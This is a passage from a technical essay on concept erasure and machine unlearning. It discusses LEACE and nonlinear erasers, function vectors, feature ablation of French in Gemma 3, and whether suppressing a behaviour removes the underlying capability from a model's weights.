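and add up their outputs. Before the edit, the total is exactly 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. After the edit it is at least 0.51 with a carry and at most 0.38 without one. Comparing the total with ½ therefore gives the right answer for all 100 pairs. For 7 and 8, the total is 0.78.

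### A new decoder and the network's own weights

The 45 hidden units show what a decoder could do with the erased activations. A frozen network has to make do with the weights it already has, and these may read the carry in another way. Suppose the trained network first computes the sum,

s = 0·u₀ + 1·u₁ + … + 9·u₉ + 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 9·v₉

and then the carry, as ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10). After LEACE, s equals 9 for every pair of digits, because the edit removes exactly the variation that these weights pick up. The carry comes out as 0 every time. If the network found the last digit by some other route, it would now answer 75 to 47 + 38.

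If training had instead produced the 45 units and the comparison with ½, the same eraser would cause no errors, even without retraining.

| How the network stores the digits | What follows the eraser | Pairs with the right carry after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | Any layers at all | at most 55 of 100 |
| Twenty units | Frozen weights that compute the sum | 55 of 100 |
| Twenty units | Frozen weights with a unit for each carrying pair | 100 of 100 |
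| Twenty units | A newly trained hidden layer | 100 of 100 |

So linear guardedness is not sufficient to disable a computation, and it isn't necessary either. In the earlier example, the activation is (a, b) and a network computes the carry from s = a + b. If we subtract 10 from the first coordinate on every input, s is never more than 8, so both ReLU units output 0 and the network never carries. A new linear probe can still read the carry perfectly, because the shift changes only the constant the probe needs.

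The choice between the two tests depends on who will use the activations. A hospital that releases vectors to strangers has to test against new decoders, while someone who runs a fixed model with the eraser in place needs to test that model's existing weights. The two tests can give different results in practice, as the refitted profession classifier in the biography experiment showed.

### The conditions for disabling a frozen computation

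An eraser at a given place in a frozen network stops a computation that needs Z if the following all hold:

- The edit comes before the weights that use Z, and at the token position from which they get it.
- That place is a bottleneck, meaning that everything the computation needs to know about Z passes through it.
- The weights read Z only along the direction that the edit removes, or the edited activations no longer determine Z well enough for any weights to use.
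- No later layer derives Z again from what is left.

When LEACE erases a variable Z that has two values, a later unit with weights q receives q·r(x) plus a constant. Substituting the LEACE formula shows that this input is the same for every x only if q·x is a rescaled and shifted copy of linear regression's prediction of Z. The weights that computed the sum meet this condition. Any other unit whose input varied before the edit still receives a varying input afterwards, with the same average in both classes. Nothing in training guarantees that the network reads Z the way a regression probe would, so LEACE may not remove all the variation in the input of a unit that uses Z.

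Still, networks sometimes come close, most clearly in BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* gave BERT Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked, such as "The boy that holds the keys [...] to the movies", and compared the probabilities of "goes" and "go". The experiment erased grammatical number with INLP at one layer and one position at a time.

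The effect of erasing number depended on the layer, because BERT moves number from the noun to the verb. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. The direction erased also mattered. An eraser fitted to verbs did not lower accuracy when applied to the noun, nor did one fitted to nouns when applied to the verb, although each guards number on its own kind of word. Where accuracy fell, a probe also found less information about number at later layers, but accuracy held up where later layers recovered that information.

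The same experiments show how hard it can be to find a bottleneck. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun over a range of layers lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because other words in the sentence relay the information. Blocking every token's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by up to 40%, while blocking attention at any single layer had almost no effect. The noun was therefore close to being a bottleneck in the early layers, but the direct connection from noun to verb was not.

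### Do real networks have a carry to erase?

In a network trained specifically on multiplication, the carry can be a real intermediate variable. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) took activations from one problem and inserted them into another that had a different carry into a particular column. In long multiplication, carries can be much larger than 1. When activations were replaced at all layers to change one column's carry from 5 to 10, the column's output digit changed to match the new carry in 85% to 95% of cases. When they were replaced only in the early layers, later layers could still read other positions and overwrite the new value. Later layers could likewise restore a carry that was erased only in the early layers.

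The evidence from general language models is much weaker. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict the carry while Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, did addition. At the last token of the prompt, the probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then pushed the activations along the probe's direction until they reached the average position for the opposite carry. If the model used that direction, the answer with the opposite carry should have become more likely, but it gained no more than it did from equally large pushes in random directions.

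Overwriting a variable is a more drastic edit than erasing it. If overwriting had no effect, erasing the same direction at the same place would probably have none either, and the third condition in the list above would fail. But each push affected only one token at one layer, and Dalton notes that the carry could be spread over several tokens or layers or encoded nonlinearly. Copying the full activations of eight neighbouring tokens at one layer did no better. In 64 pairs of problems, it never produced the complete answer that a changed carry would imply. The model also may not use a carry in the textbook sense, as the trace of Claude's addition suggested.

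An apparent carry may also be a different variable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, swapped activations between sums with a carry and sums without one. In these sums, the tens digit of the answer always changed together with the carry. Swapping activations at the last token in the middle layers changed the answer in the expected way, as if the carry were stored there. The swap failed completely on random pairs of sums, in which the carry and the tens digit were independent, so it had probably moved the tens digit. An eraser fitted to the carry label on data where the two change together could lower accuracy simply by deleting part of the finished answer, and the result would look like proof that the model needs the carry.

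### A vector that triggers a task

Even when all the conditions hold and erasing the variable stops a behaviour, the network may still have the underlying skill if the variable only controlled when that skill was used. Language models use variables of this kind.

A model shown ten pairs of opposites and then a new word will usually answer with the opposite of that word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how a model represents the task it infers from such examples. They ran models on prompts with shuffled answers, which give little information about the task, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts. A few heads did most to restore the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs for one task is a single vector, which they call a function vector.

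They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. They tested six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, past tenses and English-to-French translation, using only words the model got right when given ten examples.

| Model | Accuracy without examples | With the function vector added |
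|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a given word usually means, it produced the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

The vector can't contain the answers, so something after it must compute the antonym of the particular word. Suppose adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "big" produced "small". Since the task also works in reverse, adding v to "small" would have to produce "big". Adding v twice would then give back the original representation, which is possible only if v is zero.

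Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors had almost no effect when added in the last layers. If a function vector were a simple offset to the output, the residual stream would carry it there equally well from any layer. They concluded that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the middle of the network, and that these computations perform the task.

The task is therefore a variable in the sense used here, and an eraser could remove it. A model shown ten pairs of opposites might then stop producing antonyms, and someone testing it with such prompts would conclude that it had lost the skill. But the eraser would only have suppressed the behaviour. The weights that find antonyms would be unchanged, and another prompt or an added vector could bring the behaviour back. The experiments added function vectors but did not erase them, so how completely an eraser would stop the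 behaviour is still a guess.

Experiments with function vectors also give a reason not to rely on what researchers can decode midway through a network. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested these vectors on 12 tasks and six models. It also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer directly to its intermediate activations, to check whether the right answer was already visible there. The vectors could steer a model to the right answer even when the logit lens did not show that answer at any intermediate layer.

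### Stopping a model from writing French

A recent experiment on Google's Gemma 3 compares what the model can produce with what it can understand. The experiment edits the model through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors are called features, like the units in the study of Claude. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes such dictionaries as containing tens of thousands of features or more, with perhaps hundreds active at a time.

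*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating one French-specific feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French. The ablation did not impair the model's comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such edits change which language the model tends to produce but not its knowledge.

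Loss on French text measures how much probability a model gives to the next French word, so it would rise if the model could no longer process French, but also if the model understood every word and had become inclined to continue in English. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ablated the two features most specific to a language and found that loss rose much more on text in that language than on other text, which it described as the loss of a specific language capability. *LangFIR* (2026) found the same selective pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma 3 study can distinguish the two explanations because it tested production and comprehension separately, and its result favours the explanation that the model still understands the language but is less inclined to produce it.

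Not all damage leaves comprehension intact. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), deliberately damaged models correctly answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions on comprehension and repetition, compared with 8.5 for the intact models.

Other evidence suggests that some language features act as switches. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) found that changing a single feature at one layer switched the output language of two Gemma models with up to 90% success. One feature can't hold the vocabulary and grammar of a language, so the rest of the network must supply them, as with a function vector.

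Switches of this kind may be rare, however. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found only one feature in Gemma 2 and one in Gemma 3 that improved translation when amplified and harmed it when ablated. Ablating another candidate lowered translation scores by 8 to 15 points, but amplifying it also lowered them slightly, so a large drop after ablation is not enough to show that a feature is a switch.

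### Feature ablation is not linear guarding

The French result does not test LEACE, because ablating a feature is a different operation. One common form of ablation, used in *LangFIR*, is a single projection along the feature's direction d, like those in INLP. That direction comes from the dictionary, whereas LEACE uses labels, such as French or not French. *LEACE* proves that a linear edit guards a variable only if it maps the covariance vector c to zero. This ablation maps only multiples of d to zero, so it would guard the French label only if c pointed exactly along d, which is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear probe could almost certainly still tell French activations from English ones.

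The other common form of ablation sets the feature's activity to zero in the autoencoder's reconstruction. This reconstruction is never perfect, and as *Language Defaults Before Content* points out, no edit to the features can change the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Information about French can also survive in that part.

The edit in the Gemma 3 study therefore most likely resembles subtracting 10 in the carry example, in that it stops a behaviour but leaves the variable linearly readable. The study is less conclusive about whether the edited model keeps the capability to write French. Understanding a language and writing it are different skills, so intact comprehension shows only that the knowledge they share has survived. The ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it lets the model write French again. Testing whether the edited model keeps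 the capability would mean trying to bring the behaviour back by other means while the edit is in place. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) does this with models trained to forget something, and tests whether the missing features can be restored in their activations.

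## Would erasing all information about the variable remove the capability?

Suppose an eraser removed everything that any predictor, linear or nonlinear, could use to predict a variable Z. The erased activations would then be statistically independent of Z, meaning their distribution would be the same for every value of Z. If this is true of the whole state at some layer (the residual stream at all token positions taken together), then by the data-processing inequality, everything the later layers compute from that state is also independent of Z.

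This guarantee is much stronger than linear guardedness. It makes success impossible on some tasks, but on others the network can still give the right answer every time.

### What independence rules out

In the earlier example, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. Suppose there are as many women as men. A classifier whose input is independent of gender has to answer "nurse" at the same rate for both groups, and whatever that rate is, at most 70% of its answers can be right. If it answers "nurse" for half of each group, it can classify 70% of each group correctly. If it answers "nurse" for 80% of each group, it can classify every woman correctly but only 40% of the men, which again averages 70%.

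In general, when Z has two equally common values, the error rate after complete erasure is at least half the total variation distance between the two classes' distributions of right answers. This distance is the largest difference between the classes in the probability that the right answer falls in a given set. It is 0.6 for the nurses and surgeons, so the error rate is at least 30%. If Z is whether a subject is plural and the task is to choose between "walk" and "walks", the distance is 1 and the error rate is at least 50%, so the edited model can do no better than guessing.

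But if the right answers have the same distribution in both classes, the distance is zero, and the bound allows perfect accuracy. This can happen even when nobody could work out the answer without knowing Z.

### Erasing an input once the network has the sum

For example, the sum of a and b modulo p is independent of a if b is uniform and independent of a. When p = 5 and b runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the sums are 2, 3, 4, 0 and 1 for a = 2, and 3, 4, 0, 1 and 2 for a = 3. Each answer occurs exactly once whatever a is, so each has probability 1/5.

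The network that Nanda and colleagues studied combines a and b in its attention layer and MLP. In an idealised version, an eraser after the MLP could remove all information about a and keep the sum. No probe of any kind could then recover a, and the network would still answer every problem correctly.

The independence holds only for the assumed distribution of inputs. If every problem had b = 3, anyone could subtract 3 from the sum to find a.

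In ordinary addition the sum does carry information about the inputs, since a total of 2 cannot come from a = 7. Erasing all information about a must therefore do some damage, but most sums can still be correct. Suppose a and b are digits from 0 to 9, with all pairs equally likely, and the erased state contains only the number from 4 to 13 that has the same last digit as a + b. For each a, each of the ten numbers occurs for exactly one b, so the state is independent of a. Yet it equals the true sum for 75 of the 100 pairs, and its last digit is right for all 100. No output independent of a can get more than 75% of these sums right.

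### Positions that reveal nothing on their own

The argument about the later layers requires the whole state to be independent of Z. Erasers such as those in concept scrubbing edit the activation at each token position separately. Even if each activation is independent of Z, the activations together can determine it.

Let C be a fair coin flip, independent of Z. One position stores Z XOR C, which is 1 when Z and C differ, and the other stores C.

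| Z | C | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For either value of Z, each position is 1 half the time. A predictor that reads only one position can do no better than guess, and an eraser that works on one position at a time has nothing to remove. But attention can copy the first bit, u, to the second position, where an MLP can compare it with the bit already there, v:

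ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) = Z

This arrangement occurs without special design whenever a variable is a relation between two tokens that the network has not yet compared, such as whether the sum of 47 and 38 is odd. It can also involve more positions. If Z is the XOR of ten fair coin flips at ten positions, any nine of the flips are independent of Z. A test for independence would therefore have to use all ten positions together, which makes the probe's input much larger.

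### The weights stay as they were

Even when complete erasure reduces the edited network to guessing, the weights that used Z remain, and they perform the same computation as before if someone removes the eraser. An engineer could merge a linear eraser into the weight matrix that follows it, but that would not change the rest of the network.

This matters a great deal if a company publishes the edited model's weights, but less if it runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot remove the eraser.

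### How much must a perfect eraser destroy?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive. Let X be the original activation and R the erased one, and suppose R is independent of Z. The eraser computes R from X alone, so

I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z) = I(R; X | Z) ≤ H(X | Z)

Here, I is mutual information, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The paper assumes finitely many possible activations, each occurring with only one value of Z, so H(X | Z) equals H(X) − H(Z). For a variable with two equally common values, a perfect eraser might therefore need to remove only one bit.

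An eraser can reach this limit when the activations in each class have the same list of probabilities. Suppose four activations are equally likely, with x₁ and x₂ in one class and x₃ and x₄ in the other. An eraser that sends x₁ and x₃ to r₁, and x₂ and x₄ to r₂, makes R independent of Z and keeps one of the original two bits. When the lists differ, the paper's eraser assigns some activations at random, which still makes R independent of Z but loses more information than the minimum.

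The limit counts the bits that remain, whether or not the network can use them. Sending x₁ and x₄ to r₁ instead would keep as much information, but a later layer might respond differently. In modular addition, let X be the pair (a, b), with both numbers uniform, and let the eraser remove a. One perfect eraser keeps only b, so later layers can guess the sum correctly only one time in p. Another keeps only a + b, which is the answer. Both reach the limit exactly, so the limit does not distinguish an eraser that destroys the capability from one that completes the calculation.

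Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, turn a similar idea into a training method. An encoder turns X into R, and a decoder rebuilds X from R and the true value of Z. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any measured dependence between R and Z. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and R is independent of Z, no other deterministic representation that is independent of Z contains more information about X. The theorem assumes that Z is independent of everything else the activation encodes, which they acknowledge is idealised. It also does not guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction and independence between R and Z.

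They describe R as a function of what remains of the activation once Z is set aside. Modular addition shows that this description is too strong. The encoder can output a + b, since a decoder that receives a can subtract it to recover b. Both conditions hold, but R depends on a as well as b. A perfect eraser may also remove very little, because the decoder can restore the original activation exactly when given the value of Z.

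### How close do nonlinear erasers come?

Early attempts extended linear erasure with kernels. A kernel method implicitly computes many nonlinear features of an activation, such as the squares and products of its coordinates, and applies a linear method to them. In the earlier example, x is 0 for one class and ±1 for the other, so a linear predictor cannot predict the class from x but can predict it from x². Erasing Z linearly from the pair (x, x²) would remove the signal in x² too.

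In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this on gender in GloVe word vectors. They erased gender in a kernel's feature space, trained a small network to make the equivalent change to the original vectors, and tested whether attackers could recover gender from the network's output. When the attacker used the same kernel as the eraser, its accuracy fell from over 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. Most other attackers could still recover gender. An attacker using a polynomial kernel with different settings was right 98% of the time, and an MLP with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

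The edits did little harm, which fits with how little they removed. The agreement between the vectors and human judgements of word similarity barely changed. Editing BERT's vectors for biographies with one of the kernels lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 76.9% to 74.2%.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* why the protection failed to transfer. Linearly erasing Z from a kernel's features guards it only against linear predictors that use those features. A predictor that applies a further nonlinear function can recover Z, just as an MLP can after LEACE.

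Later methods try to match the full distributions of the classes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection called LEOPARD to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only if two distributions are identical. LEOPARD is a linear map, like LEACE, but it removes many more dimensions. In its stronger version, LEACE first equalises the class means. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train neural networks as erasers, on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies:

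| Eraser | Gender accuracy of an MLP | Profession accuracy of an MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

With 50 dimensions left, the MLP predicted gender barely better than guessing, but it also lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when predicting professions. On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than the two older methods. It left more information about the writer's dialect, which the dataset uses as a label for race, and caused a larger drop in accuracy at predicting sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear map when a variable is stored nonlinearly.

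Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a series of small neural networks, each of which makes the vectors less dependent on Z. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which, with suitable kernels, is zero only if two variables are independent. Each network is also trained to keep its output dependent on the original vectors and, if labels are available, on a chosen task. In their tests, the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell to about chance. On fine-tuned BERT vectors, the best competing method left probe accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

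The loss in profession accuracy varied with the model that produced the vectors. With vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, Obliviator finished erasing gender with only a mild loss, provided it had the profession labels during erasure. The loss was larger with vectors from BERT. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on how a model mixes the two variables, and not necessarily on how they are related in the world. However, better vectors cannot remove the loss completely. Where men and women have different professions, as in the example of the nurses and surgeons, predictions that are independent of gender must include some errors.

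Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the side effects by keeping edited activations close to ones that real inputs produce. Their method trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation in a direction that makes the variable harder for the probe to predict. It moves activations only along directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary, and it retrains the probe every eight rounds. A stronger version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest difference between the classes' covariances.

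They tested it on three variables (gender, sycophancy and safety) in 13 language models, which gave 39 settings. Each setting had a second variable that the eraser was supposed to leave alone, such as profession when erasing gender. When accuracy on that variable could fall by at most 3 percentage points, the number of settings in which a new MLP came within half a point of chance was:

| Method | Settings at chance, out of 39 |
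|---|---|
| LEACE | 5 |
| Obliviator | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 32 |

The difference was greatest for gender, which is strongly associated with profession. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator in none. The restriction to natural directions seems to matter, since a version without it left 6 to 10 points of leakage on average, even counting only the settings where that version stayed within the limit.

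These are large improvements over the kernel methods, but they do not establish independence. Avitan and colleagues point out that they tested with one kind of probe, an MLP with 128 hidden units, and that their results do not rule out recovering the variable by other means. The side effects of erasure were also measured with newly trained probes and classifiers, so the results do not show how well a model's existing later layers would work with the edited activations. Testing this with Obliviator may require further changes, because its output can have a different number of dimensions from its input.

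### Information that no practical probe could find

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no tractable method can hide a variable from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspected that erasing a variable is at least as hard as extracting it, and noted that in the worst case the activations could contain it in encrypted form.

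Suppose the activations contain a string of random bits, r, together with Z XOR F(r), where F depends on a secret key and its output looks random to anyone without that key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient probe could predict Z noticeably better than chance, so a method that trains its eraser against such probes would receive no signal about what to remove. But a network with the key in its weights could compute F(r) and recover Z exactly.

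This is a worst case, and none of the experiments above suggests that language models encrypt their variables. But it does show that failed probes cannot prove independence, no matter how many are trained. The activations contain the ciphertext, but the key needed to read it is in the weights, which are not part of the probe's input.

### Learning from erased data

A network trained on erased data can adapt to whatever the eraser leaves behind. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) tested how well networks do this in image classification. Quirke and Belrose treated the pixels as the activations and the image's class, such as ship or frog, as the variable. After LEACE, every class had the same average image, so a linear classifier trained on the edited images could do no better than guess. They then trained neural networks from scratch on those images.

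LEACE consistently slowed learning and raised the final loss. To measure the difficulty, Quirke and Belrose trained each network on larger and larger parts of the dataset and combined the resulting losses into one number, the description length, which is lower when the classes are easier to learn. These are the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after they had rescaled every pixel to the same mean and variance:

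| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | After QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LeNet is an early image network, while ConvNeXt and Swin are modern ones. LEACE raised the description length by 2% to 19%. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 units did not seem to reduce the difficulty.

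Quirke and Belrose report losses, not accuracies, so it is hard to say how many images the networks still classified correctly. The MLP's loss in the table after QLEACE, 11.41, did not vary between runs to two decimal places, as one would expect if the network never improved on guessing. If 11.41 is the loss from guessing, the MLP kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing after LEACE. The networks had learned much of the skill from images in which the answer was linearly guarded.

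QLEACE extends LEACE to quadratic predictors, which can also use squares and products of pixel values. It gives all classes the same covariances as well as the same means. On CIFAR-10, this made learning even harder for the simpler networks. For ConvNeXt and Swin, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, but then dropped sharply and ended up lower than on the unedited images. The same happened with small MLPs on another dataset, CIFARNet.

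The reason is that QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so it has to know the class of every image it edits. A single pixel is enough to show how this can add information. Suppose the pixel is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability in class A, and 0 or 2 with equal probability in class B. If the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier is right two thirds of the time. Both classes already have mean 1, but their variances differ, so QLEACE stretches class A and shrinks class B:

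| Class | Values before QLEACE | Values after QLEACE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2 | −0.11, 1, 2.11 |
| B | 0, 2 | 0.09, 1.91 |

The means and variances now match, so no quadratic predictor trained with a convex loss can beat a constant guess. But the two classes no longer share any values, so a network that learns to make fine enough distinctions can classify every example correctly. In real images, pixel values lie between fixed limits, and each class's transformation moves those limits differently. Quirke and Belrose suggest the networks learn to recognise the resulting shapes.

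The data-processing inequality guarantees that an eraser that sees only the activation cannot add information about the class, but this guarantee does not cover an eraser that also receives the label. Quirke and Belrose therefore tried a variant of QLEACE that applies the same transformation to every image, so it cannot add class information, but it removes only part of the quadratic signal. In most cases, networks learned more easily from images edited with this variant than from images edited with LEACE alone, even though the variant begins by applying LEACE. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions in which the classes' variances differ most also made the images easier to learn from in general, but their test of this explanation was inconclusive.

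## What has to be shown before a capability counts as removed?

Networks can learn a skill from erased data, and further training can also bring back a skill that a model has stopped showing. A low score after an edit therefore does not settle whether the skill is gone. It helps to separate three claims about an edited model:

| Claim | What it concerns | What supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
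| The variable is guarded | Activations at one place in the network | Equal class means, or linear probes that do no better than a constant | Whether nonlinear layers can recover the variable, and whether the network uses it |
| The behaviour is suppressed | Outputs on the prompts tested | Accuracy close to zero or to chance | Whether other prompts or a little training would bring the behaviour back |
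| The capability is removed | Weights | Failure at every form of the task, and relearning no faster than in a model that never had the skill | Whether the tests were varied enough, and whether the comparison model was the right one |

By the earlier definition, a model that fails every multiplication problem lacks the capability to multiply, whatever its weights contain. If we say the capability has been *removed*, we also claim that the weights no longer contain the mechanism for multiplying.

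None of the three claims implies the next. In the example with twenty on/off units, LEACE guarded the carry, but a network with a unit for each carrying pair still computed the carry. Switching off the French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed a behaviour but left the weights unchanged, as an eraser does, so it could not establish the third claim.

### Blocking a skill's output

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove whole skills, such as solving maths problems or writing Python, without any training. Both methods start by running the model on examples of the skill and recording the values of its MLP neurons.

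The first method, Neuron Adjust, changes individual neurons while the model runs. Suppose a neuron's input averages 2 on maths problems, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on coding problems, with a standard deviation of 0.5. To suppress maths and keep coding, the method targets values that are more typical of maths than of coding. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the maths average, so the method moves it to 0.5, which is one standard deviation above the coding average, and then reflects it about the coding average to get −0.5. Whether it changes a given value is random, but the probability is higher for values more typical of maths.

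The second method, Key Space Detection, treats the neurons of a layer together. It draws a box around the average activation for the skill, extending a chosen number of standard deviations along every coordinate. If a new activation falls inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations contained the activations for nearly all the maths problems, and none for the coding problems fell inside until the box extended beyond 20.

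Li and colleagues used this method to block both skills at once in Llama-3-70B. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and MBPP is a set of short Python exercises.

| Test | Original model | With Key Space Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

The method adds a detector and a refusal to an unchanged model, so these scores support only the claim that the skills are suppressed, not the paper's description of them as effectively erased. The detector is applied at the last MLP layer, by which point the model has done nearly all of its computation for the next token.

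The method also depends on a detector that uses the activations to identify which skill a prompt calls for. An eraser that hid this information thoroughly enough would disable the detector, and the model would go back to solving the problems.

Neuron Adjust does alter the computation, but less selectively. When Li and colleagues used it to suppress German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic in Llama-3-8B, performance in one or more other languages also fell significantly. An older method permanently deletes neurons. When it was used to remove coding but keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of their neurons deleted. Coding and maths probably share neurons, so it is hard to remove one skill by deleting neurons without damaging the other.

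### Equivalence to a model that never saw the data

Machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model forget some of its training data, has a strict standard for success. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. An unlearning method is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured in the weights or in the outputs, is at most some tolerance.

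Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much research on language models uses the word "unlearning" without meeting or even testing this standard, and they give several benchmarks as examples. TOFU compares the edited model with a retrained one, but several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count wrong answers as forgetting. MUSE compares the two models when it tests for privacy leaks, but its test for memorised text treats less overlap with the original answer as better. WMDP, which tests knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber hazards, has no defined set of data to forget and measures only how far accuracy falls.

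Counting failed test questions can overstate how much a model has forgotten. Suppose a model retrained without the data in F still answers 30 of 100 test questions correctly, by inference from other things it has learned. A model that refuses every question scores 0, so it appears to have forgotten more. But it behaves differently from the retrained model, and its weights may still contain everything it learned from F.

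Yoon and colleagues are most concerned about what they call derived capabilities. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission, and later has to remove the solutions' influence. If the model no longer reproduces the solutions but keeps the general reasoning ability it gained from them, that influence remains. The test should therefore use new maths problems and compare the model's results with those of a model that never saw the solutions.

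Retraining a large model from scratch is often too expensive, so they accept substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a saved copy of the model from before it saw F, as long as researchers say what the substitute approximates. One objection is that a company may only need its model not to answer. They agree that this is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs, but they want researchers to call it suppression.

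Even when applied correctly, the retraining standard tests whether data have been forgotten, not whether a skill has been removed. If the data to be forgotten are one textbook on multiplication, a model retrained without it will still learn to multiply from the rest of its training data, so perfect unlearning would leave the skill intact. To use retraining as a standard for a capability, researchers have to remove all the data that teach it. Those data are harder to define, since even a collection of recipes contains some multiplication.

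### Failure at every form of the task

A skill counts as absent only if it fails in all its forms. A model that can no longer complete "7 × 8 =" may still work out the cost of seven tickets at eight pounds each. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it. A test of only written sums would also miss cases like the journal citation in which Claude used one of its addition features.

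A benchmark can have many tests and still cover only a narrow part of a capability. *Reveal and Release* (2025) trained a model to forget how to code, using the model's own answers to MBPP exercises as the data to forget and maths problems as the data to retain. The model's score on MBPP+ fell to zero, which the paper describes as near-complete removal of coding ability. MBPP+ has 35 times as many test cases as MBPP, but the extra cases only check each program more strictly. They don't cover longer programs, other programming languages or correcting faulty code. Even with more varied prompts, a model's failure to answer can't show whether the machinery for coding is missing or only switched off.

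### Removing multiplication and division

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested that distinction on arithmetic. They trained a transformer with about 300 million weights on English text and on all four arithmetic operations, given as equations and as word problems. They aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They also trained a second model, the oracle, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division, so it never learned those two operations.

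They then trained the first model to match the oracle's output probabilities on all kinds of problem, including multiplication and division. The difference between the two models' outputs approached zero, so by this measure the edited model was close to perfect.

Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training both the edited model and the oracle on multiplication and division for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and kept the best result for each model at every point in training. The edited model regained the skill much faster than the oracle learned it, so it had evidently kept something useful for multiplying that did not show in its outputs. They found the same with a smaller model that they trained on English and Korean and then matched to a model trained only on English.

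Under the retraining standard, a researcher who compared only the outputs of the edited and retrained models would have accepted the edited model, even though its weights still gave it a head start.

The experiment included a third model, which started with random weights and learned to imitate the oracle, a process called distillation. This model relearned multiplication at almost the same speed as the oracle. The third model and the edited one had the same teacher and training data and ended up with nearly the same outputs, but they started from different weights.

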